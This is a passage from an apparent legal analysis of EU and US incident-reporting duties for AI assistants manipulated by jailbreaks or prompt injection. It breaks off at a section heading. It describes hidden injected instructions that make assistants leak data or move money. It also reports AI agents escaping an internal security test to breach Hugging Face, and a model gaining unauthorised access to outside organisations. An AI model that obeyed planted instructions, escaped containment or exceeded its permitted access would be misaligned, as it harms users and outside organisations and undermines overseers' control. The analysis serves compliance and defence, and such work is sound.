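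An invented statement is therefore better treated as a failure of accuracy. But many such answers are only partly invented. An answer that combines a false diagnosis with a real name and policy number still discloses the name and number, and may reveal that the person is a customer. The company has to compare the output with its records before deciding which rules apply.

### The GDPR's notices and the internal record

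The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. This will usually be the deployer. Under Article 33 the controller must notify the national data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the controller notifies late, it must give reasons.

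Article 34 of the GDPR separately requires the controller to tell the people affected by a breach, but only when the breach is likely to put them at high risk. The controller must do so "without undue delay", with no fixed deadline. The duty does not apply if the recipient cannot read the data, for example because they are encrypted. This exception will seldom help the operator of an assistant, because an assistant discloses data in plain sentences.

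A breach that affects a single customer can be enough to require notifying the authority. In another example from the EDPB's annex, a bank customer receives somebody else's monthly statement. The board expects the bank to investigate briefly, notify the authority and find out whether the same flaw affects others. The bank has to tell the statement's owner only if the risk to them is high. An assistant that shows one customer another's account closely resembles this case.

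According to the EDPB, the 72 hours start when the controller has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that an incident has compromised personal data. A detector's alert falls well short of this, because most alerts on a busy service can be false. The EDPB allows a short investigation first, during which the controller does not count as aware.

However, the board expects controllers to act on any initial alert, and a company that delays may be treated as having failed to notify. Staff cannot investigate thousands of alerts a day, so a company could have software pick out the flagged exchanges that retrieved another customer's record. Poor detection is no defence, because the board regards the ability to detect breaches as part of the security that Article 32 requires. A failure to notify can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, and inadequate security is a separate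 infringement.

A company can report before it understands the attack. It can notify in phases, and it faces no penalty if the event turns out not to be a breach. If the same manipulation exposes the same kind of data many times within a short period, the company can report all the breaches in one notice.

The model's provider, or the vendor that built the assistant, will often be a processor, which handles personal data on the controller's behalf. A processor that becomes aware of a breach must tell the controller without undue delay, and it does not assess the risk first. The controller normally counts as aware once the processor tells it. When one incident affects several of a processor's customers, the processor must inform each one. Deployers can thus learn of an attack that also hit others, if it compromised personal data and the processor noticed.

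A company that takes a manipulated assistant offline should also consider the loss of availability. The EDPB contrasts a hospital that may have to cancel operations because it cannot reach patients' records with a media company that cannot send its newsletter. If customers can still get their information by phone or through the website, the loss may be negligible.

The controller must keep an internal record of every personal data breach, including those too minor to report to the authority. The record covers the facts of each breach, its effects and the company's response, and the authority can inspect it. This gives supporters of the near-miss view part of what they want, but other companies never see the record, and it does not have to include a bypass that involves no personal data.

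### NIS2: a broad definition and a high threshold

NIS2 mostly covers medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including energy, transport, banking, health and digital infrastructure. Because it is a directive, member states apply it through their own laws, and the details vary by country.

Article 6 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of services provided through network and information systems. The data need not be personal, and the definition does not separately require a breach of security. If someone manipulated a hospital's AI assistant into giving patients the wrong opening hours, that could arguably be an incident, since the service no longer gave reliable answers.

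Such a broad definition is tolerable because organisations must report only significant incidents. GÉANT, which runs Europe's research network, summarises the threshold as severe operational disruption, financial loss, or material or non-material damage to others. Under Article 23 of the directive, an incident capable of causing such effects also qualifies. An injection that gave an attacker control of a hospital's appointment system might therefore be significant even if staff regained control before any patient missed an operation.

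Under Commission Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, an incident at a cloud provider, online marketplace or certain other digital companies is significant if it causes a direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. For a cloud provider, a suspected malicious act that compromises the integrity of data can be significant even without such a loss. If every changed answer counted as compromised data, a company that serves a model from the cloud might have to report every successful injection, however trivial. This is a good reason to treat a changed output as a loss of integrity only if somebody stores or relies on it.

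The organisation sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and states in it whether it suspects a malicious act. It sends a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, and a final report is due a month after that notification. The reports go to the national authority or to the computer security incident response team (CSIRT), a public body that helps organisations deal with attacks. The final report has to cover the likely root cause, so an organisation that kept only its assistant's answers may struggle to write it.

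### DORA: what makes a financial firm's incident major

Banks, insurers, investment firms and crypto-asset service providers report incidents under DORA, which takes precedence over NIS2's reporting rules. DORA's definition of an incident is closer to the GDPR's than to NIS2's. An unplanned event must both compromise the security of network and information systems and adversely affect data or the firm's services, so a rude answer, which meets neither condition, is not an incident.

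Firms have to report major incidents. Under Delegated Regulation 2024/1772, an incident is normally major if it affects critical services and reaches at least two of the following thresholds:

- **Clients and transactions:** it affects more than 10% of the clients using the service or more than 100,000 clients, or passes similar limits for transactions and financial counterparts.
- **Reputation:** the media report it, for example, or different clients complain repeatedly.
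- **Duration:** it lasts more than 24 hours, or it stops a service that supports a critical or important function for more than two hours.
- **Geography:** it has an impact in at least two member states.
- **Data:** a loss of availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements.
- **Cost:** costs and losses exceed €100,000.

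If a screenshot of a jailbroken assistant reached the newspapers, the incident would meet one threshold, but it would still need to affect critical services and meet a second threshold.

Under DORA, successful, malicious and unauthorised access to the firm's systems can also make an incident major by itself if it may lead to data losses. This rule concerns access to the system, whereas under the GDPR it is enough that the wrong person received the data. An attacker who takes over an assistant with hidden text uses its credentials much as a thief uses a stolen password, which suggests unauthorised access. A firm could reply that the attacker only sent a message through a channel open to every customer. The comparison with a stolen password is more convincing when the assistant can open files and move money than when it can only answer questions. An injection could still be a personal data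 breach even if it does not qualify as unauthorised access under DORA.

If small incidents with the same apparent root cause occur at least twice within six months and together meet the criteria for a major incident, the firm must treat them as one. This rule could cover a jailbreak technique that several customers try in turn, but only for firms that log the smaller events well enough to connect them.

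A firm must send the first notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. Suppose an insurer becomes aware of an incident at 9:00 on Monday. If it classifies the incident as major at 14:00, it has until 18:00 that day. If it does so at 8:00 on Tuesday, it has only until 9:00. If it first recognises on Wednesday that the incident is major, it has four hours from then. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one. GÉANT's comparison gives only 24 hours, 72 hours and one month, so a firm that relied on it could miss the four-hour limit.

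### Is a jailbreak technique a vulnerability in a product?

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products and severe incidents that affect a product's security. Manufacturers must notify the coordinating CSIRT and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, simultaneously, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. Most of the Act's other duties begin in December 2027, but the law firm Jones Day (2026) points out that the reporting duty already covers products sold before then.

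Many enterprise assistants fall outside the Act because they are not products. The Act covers hardware and software placed on the market, and remote processing that the manufacturer is responsible for and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. An assistant that runs only on a company's website will usually not qualify. A phone app with a built-in assistant is more likely to, and if the app's maker also runs the model on its own servers, the servers can count as part of the product. An insurer that publishes such an app may itself be a manufacturer.

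The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. "Susceptibility" seems a good description of a language model's tendency to follow planted instructions. If a malicious email makes an email app's assistant forward private messages, the user suffers the same loss as if a bug in ordinary code had leaked them.

This tendency may count as a vulnerability even if all language models have it and no update removes it. A manufacturer could object that every such product would then be permanently vulnerable and that reports would reveal nothing new. But FAR.AI's tests suggest that susceptibility depends partly on the particular product, and a manufacturer can report a specific technique that works against its product instead of the general weakness. The deadline for the final report runs from when a corrective or mitigating measure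 becomes available, so a new classifier or tighter permissions could count as such a measure without fully removing the weakness.

A vulnerability is reportable only if someone has actively exploited it. Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ Reporting Obligations* sets out the Act's definition, which requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited the vulnerability in a system without the system owner's permission. This excludes researchers who test a product in good faith and anyone who jailbreaks a model on a computer they own. A user who jailbreaks a model on the maker's servers has no such permission, but according to the Act's recitals, active exploitation concerns a security breach that affects users or other people. A user who only obtains a forbidden text for himself probably causes no such breach.

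A working prompt injection technique can therefore be a reportable vulnerability when attackers use it against a product's users, but a jailbreak that only produces forbidden content generally is not. Microsoft makes a similar distinction between its two lists.

The European Commission published non-binding guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026. The Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* presents the guidance as help with questions such as remote data processing, open-source software and reporting, and mentions neither jailbreaks nor language models. The guidance on remote data processing helps to decide whether an assistant is part of a product. Whether a model's susceptibility to manipulation is a flaw in that product still depends on how the Act's definition is interpreted.

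A manufacturer that disputes that a technique is a vulnerability must still consider whether a severe incident has occurred. An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions. It is also severe if it leads, or could lead, to malicious code running in the product or on a user's systems. An injection that hijacks an agent could meet either test.

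Both kinds of event require an early warning within 24 hours of awareness and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or mitigation for a vulnerability, and within a month of the fuller notification for a severe incident. Under the Commission's guidance, a manufacturer becomes aware when a prompt initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty, according to Thomas Murray, a risk consultancy. This test closely resembles the EDPB's. ENISA's reporting platform does not yet record the moment of awareness, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), so manufacturers need their own evidence of it.

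### The proposed changes have not been adopted

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a Digital Omnibus that would amend several of these rules. It would extend the deadline for notifying a data protection authority from 72 to 96 hours and require notice only for breaches likely to cause a high risk, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Companies would report through a single EU entry point. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes the principle as "report once, share many".

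For manipulated outputs, the higher threshold would matter more than the extra day. If a company's assistant revealed one customer's postal address to another, the company might have to notify the authority under current rules, but under the proposal it could just record the event internally. The authority would then be less likely to notice that the same flaw had affected several companies. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor nevertheless supported both changes in February 2026, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*.

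Member state governments agreed their negotiating position in the Council on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they rejected the single EU portal in favour of an entry point in each country. Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. On 17 November, *Digitaler Omnibus*, a collection of articles by the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the GDPR amendments as planned. The existing deadlines therefore still apply in December 2026.

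### Triggers and deadlines in December 2026

| Law | What triggers the duty | Who reports | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Controller, usually the deployer | National data protection authority | Without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of awareness |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Personal data breach at a processor, whatever the risk | Processor, often the provider or vendor | Controller | Without undue delay after awareness |
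| GDPR, Article 34 | Personal data breach likely to cause a high risk | Controller | The people affected | Without undue delay |
| GDPR, internal record | Any personal data breach | Controller | Its own records, open to the authority | No fixed deadline |
| NIS2 | Significant incident | Organisations in the listed sectors | National CSIRT or competent authority | Within 24 hours and 72 hours of awareness; final report one month after the 72-hour notification |
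| DORA | Major incident | Financial firm | Its competent financial authority | Within 4 hours of classification and normally 24 hours of awareness; intermediate report within 72 hours of the first notice; final report one month after the intermediate report |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Actively exploited vulnerability | Manufacturer | Coordinating CSIRT and ENISA | Within 24 hours and 72 hours of awareness; final report within 14 days of a fix or mitigation |
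| Cyber Resilience Act | Severe incident affecting a product's security | Manufacturer | Coordinating CSIRT and ENISA | Within 24 hours and 72 hours of awareness; final report one month after the 72-hour notification |

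## Manipulated outputs under the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU law closest to the harm view. Its reporting duty depends on the harm an AI system leads to, whereas the duties in the data protection and cybersecurity laws depend on compromised data or services. The Act's definition of a serious incident mentions neither jailbreaks nor attackers, so a manipulated output and an ordinary error should count equally if they cause the same injury. But few manipulated outputs are reportable under the Act as of December 2026, because the harms it lists are severe and an amending law of July 2026 postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems.

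Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction involving an AI system is serious if it results in one of four listed harms, even indirectly. The main guide to these terms is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). The Commission was supposed to issue guidance by 2 August 2025 and published the draft on 26 September. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. The Commission has apparently not published one, so companies are still working from a non-binding draft with gaps marked for later completion.

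### Has a manipulated system malfunctioned?

A provider could argue that a model which obeys hidden text has not malfunctioned, because it generated text in response to text, as language models do. On this argument, the fault lies with whoever wrote the hidden text.

The draft guidance makes that argument difficult. The Commission treats a system as malfunctioning when any of its functions does not perform as intended, or when it falls short of the performance stated in its technical documentation. This applies to reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as to the intended purpose. If a provider intends its system to refuse certain requests, a bypass is a failure of that function, whoever caused it. The provider would gain little by denying that the event was a malfunction, because the Act also covers an "incident", a term it does not define. The Commission's examples of incidents or malfunctions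 include misclassifications and unexpected system behaviour.

Another passage in the Commission's draft is more favorable to the provider. It would limit reportable causation to cases where people use the system for its intended purpose or for a reasonably foreseeable misuse, and exclude incidents caused by users' "wrong, unexpected use" and unexpected errors. A jailbreak is wrong use, so whether this exclusion covers it depends on whether it is also unexpected.

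In most cases, it is hard to see how a jailbreak could be unforeseeable. A provider that installs a guardrail against jailbreaks has plainly foreseen them. Anthropic considers full robustness to jailbreaks probably impossible, and practitioners rank prompt injection as the leading risk for language model applications.

The July amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), supports this reading in its recitals, the introductory passages that courts use to interpret a law. One recital lists vulnerability to third-party attacks among the risks that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems address. Another, on a new ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, treats some circumvention of safeguards as reasonably foreseeable, including circumvention that requires no significant technical modification. Typing a jailbreak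 into a chat window requires no such modification, but because the recital explains a different rule, it supports the argument only by analogy.

That ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, is the closest the Act comes to regulating jailbreaks directly. It can apply even if the provider never meant the system to produce such images, as long as they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards include correcting observed or reported misuse. A provider that ignores a known, repeatable jailbreak for such images may therefore break the law, but the ban does not require it to report the jailbreak.

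The Commission's exclusion fits indirect injections less well than jailbreaks. An underwriter who feeds an application form containing hidden text into a scoring system is using the system as intended, and the person who hid the text is not a user of the system.

It is harder to decide whether a new technique is foreseeable. If "foreseeable" refers to the particular technique, a provider could leave unreported the novel attacks that authorities have most reason to hear about. It makes more sense to ask whether the provider could foresee that general kind of attack. Even so, the exclusion weakens one advantage of the harm view, which is that nobody has to establish how the harm came about. A provider relying on the exclusion has to find out how someone used its system, which the logs may not show.

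### Harm through other people's decisions

The Commission would treat an incident as the cause of a harm if the harm, "in its concrete form", would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. Indirect causes count. The draft gives four examples:

- A system misreads a medical image, a physician relies on it for a diagnosis or treatment, and the patient suffers harm.
- A credit scoring system wrongly marks a person as unreliable, and the lender refuses a loan.
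- A system classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify.
- A recruitment system discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only those who remain.

In every example, someone acts on a bad output, and Latham & Watkins takes this as a sign that the Commission wants a broad reporting duty. None of the examples involves manipulation, but the same reasoning would apply if one did. If hidden text in a referral letter made the system classify the patient as low risk, the doctor would miss the same condition.

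The test is harder to meet when a jailbreak only provides information. Suppose someone jailbreaks an assistant to learn how to make a poison and then injures a neighbour. If the same instructions were easy to find online, the injury might well have happened anyway. The provider could argue that its system did not cause the injury, much as Anthropic's severity scale gives no points for help that existing tools already provide. The words "in its concrete form" limit this defence, because it would not be enough to show that the attacker might have hurt someone by another method on another day.

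### Which harms a manipulated output can cause

Death and serious harm to health are the simplest criteria to apply. Under the Commission's draft, serious harm includes hospital treatment, temporary impairment of a bodily function, and psychological illness serious enough to interfere with everyday life. A manipulated medical system could cause any of these.

For critical infrastructure, the disruption must be both serious and irreversible. The Commission lists physical rebuilding, contamination of water or soil, and the loss of essential records that cannot be reliably restored, such as patient data or financial transactions, among the signs of irreversibility. An injected instruction that made an agent delete a hospital's records might qualify if the backups were also lost. An outage of a few hours would not qualify, even if it was a significant incident under the NIS2 Directive.

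The Act's third harm is an infringement of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights. The Act does not require the infringement to be serious, but under the Commission's draft it is reportable only if it significantly interferes with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights on a large scale. The Charter protects personal data, so without this limit every breach of the GDPR could arguably qualify, including a single claim file shown to the wrong customer. The Commission rejects that reading because authorities would receive reports they had no need to act on. The draft's main examples of reportable infringements are systems that exclude job applicants by ethnicity or gender, refuse credit to people from certain neighbourhoods, or frequently misidentify people of different ethnic backgrounds.

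The large-scale condition appears only in the draft, so a court could reject it. If the condition applies, one leaked file would clearly not meet it. Several hundred distorted insurance scores are harder to judge, because the Commission gives no minimum number. The draft's nearest example is a tool that infers genetic predispositions from pharmacy purchases and raises some people's premiums, which violates their rights to privacy and equality. Hidden text that raised scores for people with a particular illness would resemble this example. Text that changed scores at random would produce wrong premiums but no obvious discrimination, so the argument that it violated people's rights would have to rely on the right to data protection.

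The category of serious harm to property is difficult to apply to money. One factor in the draft is whether the damage prevents the property from serving its purpose, and the draft suggests that the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price. These tests suit physical damage, such as a burnt-out machine, better than a payment that a manipulated assistant sent to a thief. Other factors in the draft, such as the effect on someone's livelihood and whether the loss is permanent, fit better. Under those, the theft of a person's savings could qualify, but a diverted insurance payout that the insurer replaced a week later probably would not.

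### Article 73 and high-risk systems

The reporting route depends on the type of AI system involved. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, most of which the Act identifies by their use. Annex III lists uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. An ordinary customer assistant is not on the list, so its provider will usually have nothing to report under Article 73, whatever harm the assistant causes.

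Under *Article 73*, the provider must report to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, in the country where the incident occurred. It must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", broadly an unlawful act that harms people's collective interests across several member states. The first report may be incomplete. Failure to report can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins.

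A company that builds a scoring system on another firm's model and uses it under its own name is the system's provider as well as its deployer. If the company bought the system, it is only the deployer, and Article 26 requires it to inform the provider of a serious incident immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties.

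Under Article 73, the 15 days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. This may mean only that the deployer's awareness counts when the deployer has to file the report. It could also mean that the provider's 15 days start when the deployer learns of the incident, so a deployer that is slow to tell the provider would leave it less time to report. A provider would be safer counting from the earlier date.

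Article 73 requires providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The Commission's draft applies this exception to financial firms covered by DORA. If "fundamental rights" is read narrowly, a health insurer that provides its own scoring system might therefore never have to report a manipulated score under the AI Act.

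Article 73 forbids the provider to alter the system during an investigation in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes, unless it tells the authorities first. The Commission's draft lists software updates, configuration changes and modified logs as possible alterations. Security teams often react to a successful injection by first rewriting the operator's instructions or retraining a filter, and either could destroy the conditions needed to reproduce the attack. Saving a copy of the original configuration would help, but the provider should still notify the authorities before changing anything.

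### What the July 2026 amendments postponed

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending law postponed the main obligations because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for systems covered by EU product safety law, such as those built into medical devices or lifts.

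Commentators describe the new law's effect on Article 73 differently. Two law firm summaries, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, present the obligations for high-risk systems in general as moved to the new dates. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a client alert, instead gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for every remaining provision that the new law did not postpone.

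The wording of the amended Article 113 supports the client alert. The amendment postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III but does not mention Article 73, which is in a different chapter and has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026.

Article 73 currently applies to almost nobody. Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. Article 111(2) also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates from nearly all of the Act, unless their design changes significantly after those dates. Every system in use in December 2026 falls within that exemption for now. The deployer's duty to inform the provider is also in a postponed section. Orrick and Cuatrecasas are therefore close to right in practice, even though the law does not postpone Article 73 itself.

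Under the exemption, a company that keeps using a 2026 scoring system without significant design changes may never have to report under Article 73, even after the delay ends. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. Companies often replace the language model inside an application, so whether a new model counts as a significant design change is likely to become important.

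The amendments also changed where some reports go. When the same company develops both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model it is built on, the report will usually go to the European Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority. There are exceptions, including systems provided by financial institutions. Reports about systems integrated into the largest online platforms and search engines will also go to the AI Office.

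### Article 55 and the most capable models

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. The July law did not postpone this article. Providers must track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A company that only uses such a model has no duty under Article 55, although it may be the only one that knows about the harm.

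The Act sets no deadline in days for these reports, but the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for providers of general-purpose AI, does. The Commission lets providers demonstrate compliance with the Act by following the code. The table compares the code's deadlines with those in Article 73.

| Event | Article 73: high-risk systems | Code of Practice: most capable models |
|---|---|---|
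| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

Under the code, the reporting period begins when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. The provider must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The five-day category includes cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If a jailbroken model helped someone break into a company's network, the incident could fall into this category.

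The code mentions bypassed safeguards only as something the provider must describe after a serious incident. The provider has to analyse the root cause, including the inputs used and any "failures or circumventions" of its safeguards. This shows that the drafters expected some serious incidents to begin with a jailbreak, and it counts against the view that manipulation takes an event outside the definition of a serious incident. The provider also has to report patterns connected with the incident, such as data on near misses, which the code defines as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss unconnected to a serious incident does not have to be reported.

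The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement and the response. The provider can leave the root cause and any near misses for later reports, which are due at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The final report is due within 60 days of the resolution. In the meantime, other companies that use the model could face the same technique, and the code does not require the provider to warn them.

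The Commission published a reporting template for these models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. According to act legal's summary, the template covers the same information as the code, including circumvented safeguards and near misses, but neither is a separate reason to report. The firm notes that the template has no field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

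Providers learn about many incidents only from others. The code commits them to checking media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to telling users and companies that build on their models how to report incidents. A deployer that traces an injury to a jailbreak can report it to the provider this way. If the same technique causes several similar incidents within the reporting period, the provider may cover them in one report.

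### The Hugging Face breach

The first test of these rules was the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, which did not involve a jailbreak or a prompt injection. Herbosch recounts that it began when OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal security test. OpenAI had seen models escaping in late May and let the evaluation continue, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

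OpenAI notified the AI Office of the breach. Herbosch thinks the Act required this, but Hennis (2026) doubts it in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. They disagree about whether the Act covered the model and whether the breach was serious enough to require a report.

Article 2 applies the Act to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It also exempts research, testing and development before a model's release. Lawyers have argued that this exemption covers OpenAI's evaluation (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a test that reaches another company's servers has real effects. But OpenAI had not planned a real-world test, and it is unclear whether an accidental one counts. The Code of Practice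 covers the "entire model lifecycle", which suggests that its drafters wanted incidents during development reported, but a voluntary code cannot extend the Act's scope.

Whether the breach was serious enough to report is just as uncertain. It caused no death and no known failure of critical infrastructure, and a cybersecurity breach is not one of the four harms in Article 3(49). The code sets a five-day reporting deadline for such breaches, but its glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions if the two conflict. On a strict reading, a provider would therefore have to report a breach only if it also led to a listed harm, and the code would only shorten the deadline. The Commission's draft guidance suggests a different answer. In it, the Commission notes that Article 3(49) defines serious incidents only for AI systems, whereas Article 55 concerns models, and refers model providers to the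 code and to separate Commission guidelines. If that definition does not settle what counts as a serious incident for models, the code's category fills a gap and does not conflict with the Act. Providers should probably plan for this second reading, since the AI Office, which enforces Article 55, is part of the Commission.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Constantin, citing a Euronews report, writes that the Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and sent the company a request for information. Anthropic also received a request, after one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The requests do not settle whether either company had a duty to report.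 Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the Act's coverage of models that escape from tests as an open question.

If an outsider had caused the same breach of Hugging Face by jailbreaking a model already on the market, the Act would be easier to apply in one respect, because the model's provider could not rely on the exemption for testing before release. Only the seriousness of the breach would remain in dispute, and the code's five-day category would be a strong reason to report it. A jailbroken assistant that reveals one customer's file would fall well below the threshold on any of the Commission's readings, though the GDPR may still require notice within 72 hours. The uncertain cases are intrusions that compromise another organisation's systems without injuring anyone or causing lasting damage.

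However, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv says EU rules required a report, but acknowledges that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require one.

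## Manipulated outputs under United States law

No single US reporting rule covers jailbreaks. What a company must report depends on its industry, the data involved and the states where the affected people live. Most of the rules that could apply concern securities, banking, health privacy or data breaches, and none of those mentions language models. Three states also have laws on AI incidents, but these apply to developers of the largest models, not to the companies that deploy them. Fischer and Presta find that no federal law clearly requires a company to report an AI agent that breaks out of its controls. The same is largely true of jailbreaks, which create a federal duty to report only if their consequences fall under a rule written for another purpose.

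### Who or what has to be unauthorised

Many of the older rules depend on the word "unauthorized" or a similar term. They differ in what must be unauthorized, and most can apply even if the person responsible had permission to use the chatbot. The term is still awkward to apply to a customer who logged in properly and typed into a chat window the company had opened to her.

| Rule | Deciding words | What has to lack authority |
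|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Form 8-K Item 1.05 | "an unauthorized occurrence" | The event |
| New York financial services rule | "unauthorized access to, disrupt or misuse" | The access, though disruption or misuse is enough |
| Federal banking rule | "actual harm" to confidentiality, integrity or availability | Nothing |
| Federal health privacy rule (HIPAA) | "in a manner not permitted" | The access, use or disclosure |
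| California's breach law | "unauthorized acquisition of computerized data" | The acquisition of the data |
| New York's breach law | "without valid authorization" | The access to the data, or its acquisition |

If a customer manipulates a bank's assistant into showing her a stranger's account number and password, the disclosure fits the wording of every rule that covers the bank, because she had permission to chat but not to see those details. It may still fall below the rules' thresholds. If she instead talks the assistant into refunding her own purchase, the breach laws do not apply, because she obtains nobody's data. The wording of New York's financial rule still covers the refund, because obtaining a payment by manipulating software is misuse on any ordinary reading. The SEC's wording probably covers it too if the refund left a false entry in the bank's records.

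The Supreme Court considered a similar question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a police officer had searched a licence plate database in return for money. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law on computer crime, punishes people who intentionally access a computer "without authorization" or exceed the access they have. The Court held that people exceed their access when they obtain information from files or databases that are off limits to them. The officer had not done so, because he was entitled to use the database and his reason for searching it did not matter.

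By that test, a customer who gets an assistant to open someone else's file exceeds authorized access, while a claims handler who jailbreaks it to see a file she could open anyway does not. The Court left open whether the limit must be built into the software or can also be set by a contract or policy. An operator's instructions to a model fall between the two, because they are part of how the company configured the software but restrain a user only as long as the model follows them. A company's position is stronger if the assistant's tools also block access to other customers' files.

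Companies have begun to make this argument in court. In *OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical*, filed in Massachusetts in February 2025, a medical AI company accused a competitor of using prompt injection to extract its assistant's system prompt. The complaint includes a claim under the Act, but it presents only the plaintiff's argument and does not settle how the Act applies to chatbots in general.

*Van Buren* also interprets a criminal statute, under which people can go to prison. Reporting rules protect investors, patients and customers, and can apply even when no one has committed a crime. If a manipulation exceeds authorised access under the criminal law, a company should assume that it is also unauthorised under the reporting rules. A manipulation that is not a crime may still be unauthorised under those rules, so a company cannot dismiss a leak just because the user committed no offence.

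### Public companies and the SEC

Companies listed on US stock markets must disclose a material cybersecurity incident on Form 8-K, a public filing for important events. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains that they have four business days from when they determine that the incident is material. A company that discovers a manipulation on Monday and judges it material on Thursday normally has until the following Wednesday to file. It must make that judgement without unreasonable delay after discovery.

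The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence, or a series of related ones, that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a company's information systems or the information in them. When it adopted the rule in 2023, the SEC explained that an accidental exposure of customer data can qualify even if no one acted maliciously. A company therefore does not need to decide whether a customer exceeded her permission to use a chatbot, or whether hidden text or an ordinary fault caused a leak.

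The materiality requirement excludes far more manipulated outputs than the definition of an incident does. An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. One leaked file or one excessive discount will rarely meet that test. A technique that hundreds of customers use to obtain refunds might meet it, because the company must consider related occurrences together. Reputational damage also counts, but a screenshot that embarrasses a company for a week is unlikely to affect its share value.

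The filing must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact. It can omit technical details that would hamper the company's response, so a company can disclose a successful injection without publishing the injected text.

The SEC may rescind Item 1.05. It has received a *Joint Petition for Rulemaking* asking it to do so, and financial trade groups repeated the request in SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S K* (2026), arguing that the general disclosure rules already cover material incidents. Without Item 1.05, a company would still have to avoid misleading investors, but it would no longer have a fixed deadline for disclosing a material incident.

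### Banks, insurers and other financial firms

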